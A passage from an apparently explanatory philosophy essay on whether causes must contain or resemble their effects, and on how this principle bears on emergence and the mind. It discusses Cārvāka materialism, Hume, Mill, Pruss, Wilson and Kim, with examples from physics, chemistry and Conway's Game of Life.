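The Cārvākas made a similar point about the beginning of life. They called it "sheer audacity" to attribute awareness to a foetus whose senses have not developed. Śāntarakṣita answered that awareness may be present but too faint to remember, as in deep sleep. He added that nobody could know that awareness was absent in sleep unless they were aware of its absence at the time. The first suggestion is reasonable, but the second argument fails because people can work out afterwards that something was absent, just as someone who wakes to find the fire cold knows that it went out while they slept.

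Coseru interprets Śāntarakṣita's criticism as an attack on "brute emergence", the idea that anything may produce anything. The Cārvākas' position did not depend on this idea, because they held that awareness arises from one special combination of elements, a living body, and not from a heap of earth.

Buddhist thought as a whole does not clearly favour Dharmakīrti's side. Coseru reports that the contemporary philosopher Mark Siderits thinks the Buddhist practice of reducing things to their parts leads to physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical. In *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, a review of Siderits's 2025 book, Chadha and Nichols read the Buddha's early discourses as dualist.

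### Were the Cārvākas emergentists?

Bṛhaspati's statement that consciousness is "from" the elements is ambiguous. According to the eighth-century Buddhist Kamalaśīla, some commentators took it to mean that consciousness arises from the elements, and others that the elements make it manifest. The dispute between Nyāya and Sāṃkhya therefore reappeared among the materialists. Ganeri connects the manifestation reading with the ancient Greek theory that the soul is like the tuning of a lyre, which adds no powers to the wood and strings. On the arising reading, consciousness is something new and can have powers that the elements lacked. Ganeri develops this reading into a form of emergentism.

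Later sources credit the Cārvākas with the idea that the elements undergo a transformation in a living body. Ganeri interprets this to mean that the elements themselves gain new powers when they become parts of such a body, and lose them outside it. The Greek physician Galen similarly argued that elements which cannot perceive can make up a body that perceives only if their own qualities change in the process.

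A Cārvāka who holds that the elements are transformed could accept something like Clarke's claim about parts. The transformed elements have powers from which thought follows, so the whole gains nothing that its parts do not supply. But this account does not satisfy the containment principle, because the untransformed elements had no such powers and nothing that transformed them could think. The Cārvāka would still have to explain where the new powers came from.

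Coseru also calls the Cārvākas emergentists and cites Ganeri, but describes a more reductive view, in which every phenomenon reduces to the four elements and each particular mental event, such as a sharp pain, is identical with some bodily event. This fits poorly with Ganeri's reading, in which consciousness has powers that do not reduce to those of the elements in their ordinary state. The texts may not settle the matter, because Ganeri admits that the earliest statements do not mention transformation, and Coseru relies mainly on a summary by Śāntarakṣita, an opponent of the Cārvākas.

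Ganeri also wonders whether the Cārvākas influenced the British emergentists. Henry Colebrooke lectured on them in London in 1827. John Stuart Mill, who corresponded with Colebrooke as an official of the East India Company, could have heard the lecture or read it when it was published in 1837. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill contrasted the phenomena of life with the separate effects of a body's ingredients. The link is possible, but Mill's model was chemistry, and he didn't need an Indian source for that.

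Udbhaṭa, a later Cārvāka of about the ninth century, held that thinking acts back on the elements of the body and assists them. One source compares this kind of view to a traveller who starts a fire by rubbing sticks together and then uses the flames to light more wood. Matter produces the first mental events, and after that earlier mental events and the body together produce later ones. Every moment of awareness except the first then has an earlier one among its causes, which is almost everything Dharmakīrti asked for. Ganeri says that the account needs an initial "spark" of mind, and that the key issue for emergentism is whether anything corresponds to that spark.

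## Whether a cause must resemble its effect or explain it

Cudworth and Locke believed that anyone who compares matter with thought can see that matter alone could never have produced a thinking being. In *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that comparing two things can ever show whether one could cause the other. His argument threatens every version of the containment principle that rests on reflection alone.

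### Hume's refutation

Hume first states the argument he wants to refute, which he says was common "in the schools". However often we divide a body, we get only smaller bodies. Reshaping it gives a new shape, and moving it gives a new position. It would be absurd to think that motion in a circle is merely motion while motion in an ellipse is also a moral reflection, or that two round particles produce a pain when they collide and two triangular ones a pleasure. But collisions and rearrangements are the only changes matter can undergo. Since none of them gives us any idea of thought, the argument concludes that matter cannot cause thought.

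This argument changes the subject partway through. Its examples show how odd it would be for a motion to *be* a thought, whereas its conclusion is that a motion cannot *cause* one. Hume thinks the conclusion is easy to refute in any case:

1. However closely we examine a cause, we never perceive a connection between it and its effect.
2. We learn what causes what only by finding that things of one kind regularly go with things of another, which Hume calls "constant conjunction".
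3. Any two things could be constantly conjoined unless they are contrary, so that one excludes the other.
4. Nothing is contrary in this sense except existence and non-existence.
5. So, as far as we can tell before experience, "any thing may produce any thing".

Hume's example is a lever with a one-pound weight at each end. We could not learn from examining the weights that their distances from the pivot affect how they move. Yet if one arm is longer than the other, the lever tips. Someone who argues that a position of bodies cannot cause thought, because it is only a position of bodies, would have to conclude that it cannot cause motion either, though we know from experience that it does. Hume adds that we also know from experience that motion causes thought, since everyone notices that changes in the body alter what they think and feel.

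Hume passes over a difference between the two cases. Someone who knows Newton's laws and the structure of the bar can deduce that the lever will tip, but nobody can deduce a pain from the laws of physics. Hume could correctly reply that people learned Newton's laws from experience too, but those laws already explain falling stones and the orbits of planets, while a pain seems to need an extra law of its own. The lever example shows that we cannot rule out such a law by reflection, but it gives us no reason to expect one.

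Hume also offers his opponents a dilemma. If nothing is a cause unless we can perceive its connection with its effect, then there are no causes at all, not even God, because we have no idea of a power in God that would reveal such a connection. Some followers of Descartes, such as Nicolas Malebranche, held that matter has no power and that God produces the effects we attribute to it. Hume answers that thoughts and acts of will have no more visible connection with their effects than collisions do, so God would have to cause those thoughts and acts too, including the wicked ones. Otherwise, his opponents must accept that constantly conjoined things are causes and effects, which Hume says gives materialists the advantage. He does not conclude that the mind is made of matter, because he considers the question of what substance thoughts belong to unintelligible.

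Vācaspati argued that if causes did not already contain their effects, everything would arise from everything. Hume's slogan concerns only what we can rule out in advance, so he isn't accepting that result. In *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, he gives eight rules for finding out what actually causes what. One is that the same cause always produces the same effect, which we know from experience. Another is that when different things produce the same effect, they must do so through some quality they share. This rule requires the causes to resemble each other, but not to resemble the effect.

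Even so, Hume moves from a claim about knowledge to a claim about the world. A thing's nature may strictly limit what it can produce even if nobody can tell by reflection what it will produce. A person who knows no chemistry can imagine a bucket of water catching fire, but it won't. Hume connects the two claims by holding that causation "totally depends" on constant conjunction, which someone who believes that things have real powers will not accept. Such a person can keep the containment principle, but if Hume is right about knowledge, they need evidence for it from experience and cannot say, as Descartes did, that the natural light makes it evident.

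### Why like seems to come from like

John Stuart Mill tried to explain why the principle had seemed so evident. In a chapter of *A System of Logic*, included in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill*, he describes the belief that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble it as perhaps the most deeply rooted of all natural prejudices. He grants that experience encourages this belief, since a seal leaves its shape in wax, one moving body sets another moving, plants come from plants of the same kind, and memories resemble the sensations that caused them.

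But people went on to expect resemblance everywhere. Physicians prescribed the lungs of foxes for asthma, because foxes breathe well, and yellow turmeric for jaundice. Mill thought the same prejudice misled better thinkers. Leibniz and the followers of Descartes rejected Newton's account of gravity partly because they believed that only motion could explain motion. Leibniz also thought mind and matter were too unlike to affect each other, and compared them to two clocks that their maker had set to strike together. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge considered it an "evident truth" that causes and effects must have some property in common.

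Mill's best-known example is aimed at Descartes, who argued that anything in an idea that was not in its cause would have come from nothing. By that reasoning, Mill says, if there is pepper in the soup there must be pepper in the cook, "since otherwise the pepper would be without a cause". The joke is unfair because Descartes was writing about the total cause, which includes the pepper the cook put in the pot. Caramel would have been a better example, because it is brown and the white sugar, the blue flame and the cook are not.

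Caramel counts against the strict version of the principle. It is weaker evidence against the graded version, which concerns rank and not resemblance. Mill also replies to the graded version when he discusses the Roman writer Cicero. Cicero thought the Epicureans were inconsistent to hold that pleasures of the mind arise from those of the body and yet are greater. He compared this to someone being gladder at a friend's good fortune than the friend is. Mill answers that this often happens. He is right, but a defender of the graded version can reply that the two people differ only in how glad they are, while the principle is about kinds of thing.

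A defender might also appeal directly to experience, since nobody has ever seen a mind arise where there was neither a mind nor a living body. In another chapter of the same work, *Fallacies of Generalization*, Mill argues that experience can never establish that something is causally impossible. That seems too strict, since physicists have excellent evidence that nobody can build a machine that runs forever and does work without fuel. But their evidence includes precise measurements of energy in many processes, and nobody has measured anything comparable for minds.

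### What theories of causation require

Whether the containment principle has a place in an account of causes depends partly on what causation is. Kistler, in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories, and five of them matter here:

- Regularity theories: one event causes another if it comes before it, adjoins it in space and time, and events of the first kind are always followed by events of the second.
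- Counterfactual theories: one event causes another, distinct event if the second would not have happened without the first.
- Interventionist theories: one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would regularly change the second.
- Transfer theories: a cause passes some amount of a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, to its effect.
- Powers theories: things have powers by their very nature, and an effect is the manifestation of a power in suitable circumstances.

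The regularity, counterfactual and interventionist theories place no condition on what a cause is like. When a surgeon applies a weak current to the visual area of a patient's brain, the patient may see a flash of light. Flashes regularly follow the current, they would not have occurred without it, and the surgeon can start and stop them by switching it on and off. Under all three theories, the current is therefore a cause of the flash, even though it has no visual experience itself. One could add the containment principle to any of these theories, but none of them gives a reason to do so.

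All three theories have well-known problems, but the problems don't concern resemblance between cause and effect. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, objected to the regularity theory that night always comes before day without causing it. Kistler's counterexample to the simple counterfactual theory concerns microglia, cells that clear dead matter from the brain. Microglia cause the removal of this debris even though other cells, called astrocytes, would have cleared it if the microglia had failed. These theories need repair, but neither objection suggests requiring a cause to resemble its effect.

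The powers theory is closer to the scholastics' view, and it gives Hume's opponents the limit they need, since the nature of things restricts what can produce what. However, a power need not resemble its manifestation. Salt in a jar has the power to dissolve without being dissolved. A powers theorist can likewise hold that matter has the power to produce experience when it forms a brain. Unless the theorist adds that every power rests on some other feature from which the effect follows, that would satisfy only the broad version of the principle, which is trivial.

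Some philosophers, whom Linford calls Neo-Russellians after Bertrand Russell, doubt that there are causes in basic physics. One of their arguments is that causes are supposed to fix their effects and not the other way round, but in most fundamental theories the future fixes the past just as the past fixes the future. If they are right, a rule that effects never rank above their causes can't be a basic law of nature. At most it could hold for large things such as matches and brains.

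### A billiard ball and a match

The transfer theory suits the containment principle best, because on this theory a cause really does hand something over. The simplest example is a billiard ball of mass *m* that moves at speed *v* and strikes a stationary ball of the same mass head-on. If no energy goes into sound or heat, the speeds after the collision, *u* for the first ball and *w* for the second, must satisfy two equations:

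- Momentum: *mv* = *mu* + *mw*
- Energy: ½*mv*² = ½*mu*² + ½*mw*²

Dividing the first equation by *m* and squaring it gives *v*² = *u*² + 2*uw* + *w*². The second gives *v*² = *u*² + *w*². So 2*uw* = 0, and one of the balls must be at rest afterwards. It must be the first, since it cannot pass through the second, so the second moves off at speed *v*. The second ball gains exactly the momentum and energy that the first loses. The containment principle is at its most convincing here, since the first ball could not have given more momentum or energy than it had.

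Even here, though, the match between what a cause has and what it gives holds only for total momentum. Suppose the first ball strikes the second off-centre, so that they leave at 45 degrees on either side of the original line. Each ball then has forward momentum of ½*mv* and sideways momentum of ½*mv*, with the sideways momenta in opposite directions. Neither ball had any sideways momentum before, but conservation of momentum allows this because the two amounts add up to zero. A defender of the principle can fairly say that the first ball already had momentum of some kind, but that is a weaker requirement than having what it gave.

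When a match sets fire to a forest, what the match transfers explains much less. A burning match releases about a kilojoule of energy, while burning a tonne of dry wood releases some sixteen million kilojoules. Nearly all of the fire's energy was already present as chemical energy in the wood and the surrounding oxygen. Total energy is conserved, so the fire contains no energy that its causes lacked. But the flame itself is new, because its causes had that energy in another form, and conservation of energy does not determine which forms energy can take.

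Even the simplest example of the principle, the hot iron, supports it less than it seemed to, since two cold irons will warm water if someone rubs them together in it. In 1798 Count Rumford reported boiling water without fire by using horses to turn a cannon against a blunt borer. The total amount of energy stays constant, but the amount of heat can increase because motion can produce it. Until Rumford's report, many scientists had thought of heat as a fluid that flows from one body to another and never increases.

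So a true and important principle does resemble containment, but it covers only a few quantities, including energy, momentum and electric charge. To apply it to minds, one would have to show that it also covers thought or experience. The evidence suggests that it does not. A general anaesthetic can remove a person's awareness for an hour, and nobody has found that the awareness went anywhere or came back from somewhere when the patient woke.

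The transfer theory also has limits. Kistler presents it as an empirical hypothesis about causation in the actual world, so it cannot show what is impossible. It also fits some causes badly. When Mary asks Peter to stand up and he does, energy passes from her voice to his ears, but he stands because he understood her. Kistler concludes that an account of causation must explain the influence of properties as well as the transmission of physical quantities. Yet the containment principle is supposed to govern properties, such as life and thought.

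Physicists discovered the conservation laws by experiment, and Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, argues that there is no other way to discover such limits. He poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that science must conform to a prior truth about causes, since this truth either restricts what science can find or does not. Attempts to state a restriction have a poor record. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on a distant one with nothing between them, but his own theory of gravity became the leading example of such action. Nineteenth-century philosophers identified causation with determinism, which quantum theory later challenged. Norton also cites Russell's 1912 list of five failed maxims, the first of which is that cause and effect must "more or less resemble each other".

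Norton says that if talk of causes does not restrict science, it only labels what science has already found. Ohm's law states that the voltage across a conductor equals the current multiplied by the resistance. Calling the voltage the cause and the current its effect helps us picture what happens but adds no facts. Unlike followers of Hume, Norton thinks science has discovered real connections, such as the gravity by which the moon and sun raise the tides. He denies only that philosophers know anything about these connections in advance.

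A list of failed maxims does not prove the next one will fail. A defender of containment could also avoid the dilemma by offering the principle as a broad generalisation from experience. But caramel, friction and fire would then count as evidence against the strict version, and the graded version would need a ranking people could check by observation. Norton's argument is most damaging to those who, like Descartes and Cudworth, treat the principle as certain and use it to dismiss any apparent exception.

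### The appeal to sufficient reason

One reply to Hume relies on explanation instead of resemblance. The principle of sufficient reason is the claim that every fact has an explanation. A defender of containment can argue from it as follows:

1. Every fact has an explanation.
2. If an effect has a property that its total cause had neither formally nor eminently, nothing explains why the effect has that property.
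3. So no effect has a property that its total cause had neither formally nor eminently.

Step 2 is the weaker premise of this argument, though most critics will attack step 1. To explain an effect, a cause must have features from which the effect follows, as a match head does, but those features need not include the effect itself or anything greater. The principle of sufficient reason therefore supports at most a requirement that causes explain their effects, and the causes of weakly emergent properties, such as traffic jams, easily meet it.

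Strong emergence is harder to reconcile with the principle of sufficient reason, though each instance of a strongly emergent property still has an explanation of a sort. If it is a basic law that a certain brain state comes with the sight of blue, the law and the state together explain why someone sees blue, but the law itself has no explanation.

Linford gives an example that suggests a law can explain something without a cause to enforce it. Newton's physics sets no limit on speed, and five or more particles that attract one another by gravity can fly off to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so particles could also arrive from infinity without warning and for no reason. The structure of actual space and time explains why this doesn't happen, because it sets a maximum speed. This structure explains what can and cannot begin, though it causes nothing and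 does not contain what it permits. In the same way, a law could explain why feeling arises in brains and not in stones.

A strong emergentist still has to leave the law itself unexplained. Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, accepts this and argues that emergentists are committed to brute facts, or facts with no explanation, and so must reject the principle of sufficient reason. Critics have found this disreputable. In 1952 the philosopher Arthur Pap accused believers in absolute novelty of "metaphysical obscurantism", which he thought might come from an unconscious hostility to science. But the early emergentists were less eager for mysteries than this suggests. Samuel Alexander, who recommended natural piety, also confessed to "a horror of notions which the mind takes for ultimate", and thought the evidence forced him to accept them.

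Symons has two answers to the charge. One is that the principle of sufficient reason, if it applies to everything, seems to lead to an unacceptable result. Peter van Inwagen argues, roughly, that if we join every truth that could have been false into one long statement, the principle requires something to explain why that statement is true. If the explanation could have been false, it is already part of the statement and would have to explain itself. If it could not have been false, and an explanation guarantees what it explains, then the statement could not have been false either. Nothing could then have been otherwise, not even the number of leaves on each tree.

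A defender can avoid this objection by denying that an explanation must guarantee what it explains. Anna's love of the sea may explain why she moved to the coast, even though she could have stayed at home. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help the containment principle. If a cause can explain an effect without guaranteeing it, it is harder to insist that the cause must already have what it gives in order to explain the effect.

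The other answer is that science needs the principle only as a working rule. When an aeroplane disappears, investigators assume there is an explanation and would be foolish to accept that there was none. Symons thinks long experience of successful inquiry justifies this attitude, but that experience does not show that everything has an explanation. Physicalists, like emergentists, accept that some facts or laws explain others but have no explanation themselves. They differ from emergentists in holding that all of these facts and laws belong to physics.

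That is a good reply to anyone who thinks brute facts are irrational as such, but the working rule still counts against particular examples. Alexander and Broad took much of their evidence from chemistry, which they thought was independent of physics. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics, and most physicists now assume that it explains chemical bonds. Symons reports that some philosophers of chemistry disagree, but he concedes that the early emergentists' reasons were not persuasive. Anyone who proposes that a law linking brains to experience is brute should expect people to keep looking for an explanation.

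Symons adds that no list of basic laws could rule out emergence. He imagines a universe that repeatedly expands and collapses. Its inhabitants might find laws that predict every later state, yet the whole cycle might have arisen from an earlier stage that never recurs. Something new could therefore have emerged without their being able to tell. The example does not make emergence more likely, and Symons does not claim to have shown that it ever occurs.

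### Pruss's argument from understanding

Pruss also relies on the idea that causes make their effects intelligible, but in September 2025 he derived the graded version of the principle from it in detail. A few weeks earlier, Pruss (2025) had used an additional premise to reach the strict version, that whatever causes something to have a perfection must have that very perfection. Aron Wall objected in a comment that a lesser perfection may involve a limitation, in which case something more perfect need not have it. The September argument avoids this problem because it allows the cause to have a greater perfection instead.

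Besides the mathematical genius and the monkeys that type a beautiful poem, Pruss considers another apparent counterexample, a robot that puts parts together at random and makes a stronger and smarter robot. Pruss replies that the new robot is just a more sophisticated set of moving parts, so it differs from its maker only in degree. Pruss also suggests that even the monkeys have a certain beauty, because producing beauty is a kind of beauty.

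The suggestion about the monkeys is unconvincing because it treats the power to produce beauty as a way of having it, which is what made the broad version trivial. The contrast with differences of kind is more helpful. Besides consciousness and representation, Pruss asks how something with dignity could come from things without any, how the active could come from the inactive, and how an "ought" could come from a mere "is". These seem more puzzling than the robot. But, as the case of dogs and wolves showed, Pruss needs to say more exactly which differences of kind matter.

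Pruss proposes ranking types of good by whether a person can understand one through another, writing G ≤ H when it is possible to understand G by understanding H. Someone who understands what it is to play chess well thereby understands what it is to know the rules, but not the other way round, so knowing the rules ranks lower. Two types of good count as cases of the same perfection if we can understand each through the other. A perfection P is below a perfection Q when we can understand P through Q but not Q through P.

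The argument then needs two theses and two lemmas:

- The Axiological Thesis: if P is below Q in this ranking, Q is a better kind of perfection than P.
- The Causal Thesis: by understanding the cause, one understands the effect.
- The Understandability Lemma: to understand a thing, one needs to understand only the goods it has.
- The Conjunction Lemma: if one thing can have several goods together, their combination is also a good.

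The derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a cause gives its effect a good G, which is a case of the perfection P.
2. By the Causal Thesis, we can understand G by understanding the cause.
3. By the Conjunction Lemma, all the goods of the cause together make up a single good, H, which is a case of some perfection Q.
4. By the Understandability Lemma, we can understand the cause by understanding H.
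5. So we can understand G by understanding H, and P is either the same as Q or below it.
6. If P is the same as Q, the cause has P formally. If P is below Q, then by the Axiological Thesis Q is better, and the cause has P eminently.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Hume would reject the Causal Thesis. On his view, someone could understand everything about two weights and a bar and still not know that the longer arm would sink. Pruss presents the thesis as plausible on an Aristotelian view, in which causes work through their own natures. He acknowledges that both theses and the Understandability Lemma depend on controversial parts of Aquinas's system. The argument is therefore useful to Aquinas's followers, but it can't answer Hume unless they defend the Causal Thesis separately.

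The typing monkeys also cast doubt on the Causal Thesis. A zoologist could understand the monkeys and their typewriters completely without understanding the poem, because nothing about them makes that poem more intelligible than a page of nonsense. Pruss could answer that a random process isn't a cause of the poem's beauty in the relevant sense. But if chance results are exempt, someone could claim the same exemption for the first living thing or the first mind.

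Reductionists have a different reason to resist the derivation. They may accept the Causal Thesis and hold that a sufficiently intelligent being could understand minds by understanding matter. The derivation then implies that a cloud of hydrogen which eventually gave rise to minds had mind either formally or eminently. Since the cloud did not think, it would have to have had a perfection better than thought. This is very hard to believe, so a reductionist should reject the Axiological Thesis. One thing can explain another without being better than it, just as the physics of vibrating air partly explains a symphony's sound even though air is not better than a symphony.

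The argument therefore does not show by itself that matter could not have produced minds. To show that, Pruss would also need the premise that nobody could understand minds through matter. Pruss addresses this with the further idea of an irreducible perfection, which no one can understand by understanding any combination of lower perfections. Pruss thinks it plausible that such perfections exist, and considers a weaker principle that applies only to them: a cause must have any irreducible perfection it gives, or a greater one.

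This version handles the apparent counterexamples better. If the stronger robot is only a more sophisticated set of moving parts, its strength is not irreducible, and the principle does not apply to it. The genius is probably exempt too, if mathematical talent is a combination of simpler abilities. Consciousness is the most important candidate for an irreducible perfection, but the weaker principle will persuade few people about it. Reductionists deny that consciousness is irreducible, so for them the principle does not cover it. Broad thought it was irreducible, but his reason for thinking so would also have led him to deny that understanding a cause is always enough to understand its effect.

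## Which kinds of emergence conflict with the principle

Mill, who mocked the idea that causes must resemble their effects, also began the modern discussion of emergence, though he did not use the word. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, he asks what happens when several causes act together.

Mill called a combined effect homopathic when it is the sum of the effects that each cause would have had alone. If one force pushes a boat north and another pushes it east, the boat ends up as far north as the first force would have taken it alone, and as far east as the second would have. Mill called combined effects that are not such sums heteropathic. For example, sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid both burn the skin, but together they make salt and water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Mill thought that the heteropathic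 laws of chemistry and biology supplement the laws of physics without replacing them. Newton's second law relates force to acceleration but does not list the forces there are, so a special force in living things would be added to the other forces.

Nonlinear effects need not conflict with the containment principle. Doubling a car's speed quadruples its kinetic energy, but anyone who knows the formula can work this out. As Wilson (2024) notes in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, philosophers once took nonlinearity as a sign of fundamentally new powers. They had less reason to do so once people had discovered and built complex nonlinear systems without such powers.

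Broad used a stricter test in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), where he asks how far the differences between kinds of material thing are "ultimate and irreducible". A property of a whole is emergent, on his account, if nobody could deduce it from the properties of the parts, their arrangement, and the laws of combination that hold for simpler things. A "trans-ordinal law" then links the arrangement to the property. We can discover such a law only by observing an example, but we can then use it to make predictions like any other law. Even the mathematical archangel could not deduce the property, however well it calculated, because the law is a further fact about the world. Broad thought that all chemical compounds had emergent properties. He allowed that later science might show otherwise, but he made no such allowance for the way things look or smell.

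Alexander (1920), in *The Order of Qualities*, held a similar-sounding but milder view. He writes that the existence of emergent qualities has no explanation, but that each new quality is "expressible without residue" in terms of the processes from which it emerges. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, a perfect calculator could have predicted where all matter would go, even in living bodies, and would have missed only the new qualities. So Alexander's qualities add nothing to the forces of physics, whereas Mill and Broad believed in new interactions.

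Alexander did not reject the containment principle as firmly as the phrase "natural piety" implies. He suggested that time is related to space as mind is to body, so that something corresponding to mind was present even in the simplest motions. He hoped this would weaken the prejudice against treating matter, life and mind as one continuous series.

### Fewer powers or a new one

Wilson argues that a feature can depend on matter and still be distinct from it, with effects of its own, in only two ways. Wilson defines both by comparing the powers of the feature, such as thirst, with the powers of its base, the state of the whole arrangement of parts at that moment. A feature's powers are what it contributes to what a thing can do. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass.

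- Weak emergence: the feature depends on its base at the same time, and has some but not all of the base's powers.
- Strong emergence: the feature depends on its base at the same time, and has at least one power that the base does not have.

A mental state can be something new by having fewer powers than the brain state that underlies it. Suppose that a thirsty person reaches for a drink. The person would still have reached for it if a slightly different brain state had underlain the same thirst. The thirst has the powers that matter for reaching, but lacks others that belong to that particular brain state, such as its exact effect on a scanner.

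Wilson therefore defines the two kinds of emergence by the powers of the emergent feature, rather than by whether the feature follows from the parts, their arrangement and their laws. The two approaches usually agree, but Wilson's makes it obvious that a weakly emergent feature is contained in its base, since the base already has all of the feature's powers. But the base is not an earlier cause, and the arrangement of the parts may itself be new.

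Strong emergence faces the collapse objection. If a brain state brings pain with it, and the pain can make a hand move, then the brain state can apparently make the hand move too, by way of the pain. The pain then has no power that the brain state lacks. This objection assumes that if something can produce a thing, it has whatever that thing has. The same assumption made the broad version of the containment principle trivial. Wilson replies, in part, by distinguishing powers that something has directly from powers it has only through something else. Defenders of the containment principle need the same distinction if the principle is to rule anything out.

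Wilson also replies by tying powers to the basic interactions of nature. Magnets attract pins because of electromagnetism, not gravity. A strongly emergent power would depend at least partly on an interaction unknown to physics that operates only in sufficiently complex things. Wilson cites the weak nuclear interaction as a precedent, because physicists proposed it when certain nuclear decays seemed to violate conservation laws. Experiments on more complex things could in principle reveal something similar.

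So far, Wilson finds little support for strong emergence outside the mind, and rejects the best-known arguments that consciousness is strongly emergent. One, by Frank Jackson, resembles Broad's argument about the archangel. Jackson imagines a scientist, Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour vision inside a black and white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she learns something new, so the physical facts seem to leave something out. Wilson replies that Mary did not know all the physical facts, because we can learn some of them only by having the experience. This reply assumes that experiences might be physical, which is the point in dispute, but it shows that Jackson's argument does not settle whether consciousness is strongly emergent. Wilson does argue that free will is strongly emergent.

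### Testing the versions

The following tests count everything that was there beforehand as the cause, and assume that nothing higher, such as God, was also at work.

The first case is vapour from a kettle condensing on a cold window. The vapour is not liquid, because its molecules move about separately. The cold glass slows them down. Each molecule is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen end, so slow molecules attract each other enough to stay together but can still slide past one another. Water is liquid when its molecules behave this way. The strict version of the principle rules this out, because neither the vapour nor the glass was liquid. Since vapour does condense, the strict version is false. The graded version allows it, because liquid water does not rank above vapour. The broad version allows it, because the vapour and the cold glass together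 had the power to produce a liquid.

Conway's Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, provides a case in which we can check every step. It consists of a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and a few rules. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. The pattern called a glider has five live cells, shown here as O:

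```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell dies because it has only one live neighbour, and the cell below the middle of the row of three comes alive because it has three. After four steps the original shape reappears, one square further down and one to the right. The rules are the same everywhere, so the glider keeps travelling until it meets something.

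No cell ever moves, so only the pattern travels. Gliders can also arise from patterns that are not gliders. The R-pentomino, a different group of five cells, produces its first glider after 69 steps. The strict version forbids this. But everything a glider does follows from the cells, their arrangement and the rules, and Wilson gives reasons for counting gliders as weakly emergent. The graded version allows gliders unless a travelling pattern ranks above a stationary one, and it is hard to see why it would.

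Common salt is a more difficult case if we accept Broad's view of chemistry. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a poisonous gas, but salt dissolves quietly and seasons food. Quantum mechanics has probably proved Broad wrong about compounds. But if he had been right, salt would have had strongly emergent properties, which would have conflicted with the strict version of the principle but not with the graded version. Salt has no more life or mind than sodium does, so its properties could have been strongly emergent without ranking above their cause.

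Finally, suppose that the first animal to feel pain had parents that felt nothing, and that its pain could make it pull its leg away from danger. Suppose too that this power did not follow from anything about its nerve cells. The strict version of the principle rules this out, and so does the graded version if creatures that feel rank above those that are merely alive. The broad version allows it because it allows anything that actually happens.

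The table has two columns for the graded version, because its verdicts depend on how we rank things.

| Case | Strict version | Graded version, ranking by life and mind | Graded version, ranking by what follows | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity of water | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Glider | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Salt, as Broad saw chemistry | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
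| Strongly emergent power of pain | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

Ranking by life and mind, as Aquinas did, gives the wrong results for anyone who wants to forbid only strong emergence. It allows Broad's salt, and it also forbids too much. Suppose life follows from chemistry as a traffic jam follows from the cars. Living things would still rank above lifeless ones, so the graded version would imply that lifeless matter could not produce them, even though no strong emergence was involved.

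The graded version needs a different test of rank if it is to forbid only strong emergence. An effect would rank above its cause if it had a power that did not follow from the parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them. This test gives the results in the fourth column. But the graded version then gives no reason to reject strong emergence, because it amounts to the claim that strong emergence never happens. Pruss's idea of an irreducible perfection combines the two tests. It would forbid only the pain in the table, unless the behaviour of salt counts as a perfection. This principle is better than the one either test gives alone, but it too needs an argument that an emergentist could accept.

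### Kim's causal inheritance principle

Jaegwon Kim, a leading critic of emergence, defended a principle about realisation that resembles containment. One property realises another when having the first is a way of having the second, as having a spring and a snapping bar is a way of being a mousetrap. Kim's causal inheritance principle is that a realised property gets all its causal powers from whatever realises it on a given occasion. Yates (2016), in *Demystifying emergence*, finds two forms of the principle in Kim's work: a milder one, in which the realised property has no powers beyond those of its realiser, and a stricter one, in which the two have exactly the same powers.

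The principle is very plausible for mousetraps. Being a mousetrap means having something that catches mice, and in a spring trap the spring and bar do the catching. Yates agrees that the principle holds for any property defined by what it does. Many philosophers think mental states are like this. On their view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes people cry out. If so, the nerve cells seem to do everything the pain does. Kim concluded that such higher-level properties are causally redundant.

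Both principles deny that something derived can have more than its source. But a realiser exists at the same time as the property it realises, and a spring does not produce a mousetrap the way a factory does, so Kim's principle is closer to Clarke's claim about parts than to a claim about efficient causes. It also does not refute strong emergentism, because strong emergentists deny that emergent properties are realised at all. Wilson accepts the milder form of Kim's principle but rejects the stricter one, which leaves room for weak emergence.

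Yates rejects even the milder form, and uses the shape of a water molecule as a counterexample. The molecule has two bonds, each joining the oxygen atom to a hydrogen atom. Each bond is more negative at the oxygen end, and this separation of charge has a strength of about 1.5 debye, the usual unit. The bonds meet at an angle of 104.5 degrees, so their effects partly reinforce each other:

2 × 1.5 × cos(104.5° ÷ 2) ≈ 1.84 debye

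If the water molecule were straight, like carbon dioxide, the two effects would cancel out. Because it is bent, it can line up with an electric field, which is how a microwave oven heats food. Its uneven charge also lets it bond to other water molecules, which is why water is liquid at room temperature.

We define a shape by its geometry, not by what it does, so the reasoning about mousetraps does not apply to it. Yates argues that the shape gives the molecule a power that the shape's realisers do not. Someone might object that the calculation can leave out the shape and use only the distances between the atoms. The hydrogen atoms are 1.58 times as far from each other as each is from the oxygen atom. Pythagoras's theorem then gives 0.61 in place of the cosine, and the answer is the same. Yates replies that these ratios express the angle in another way, so the calculation still relies on the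 shape.

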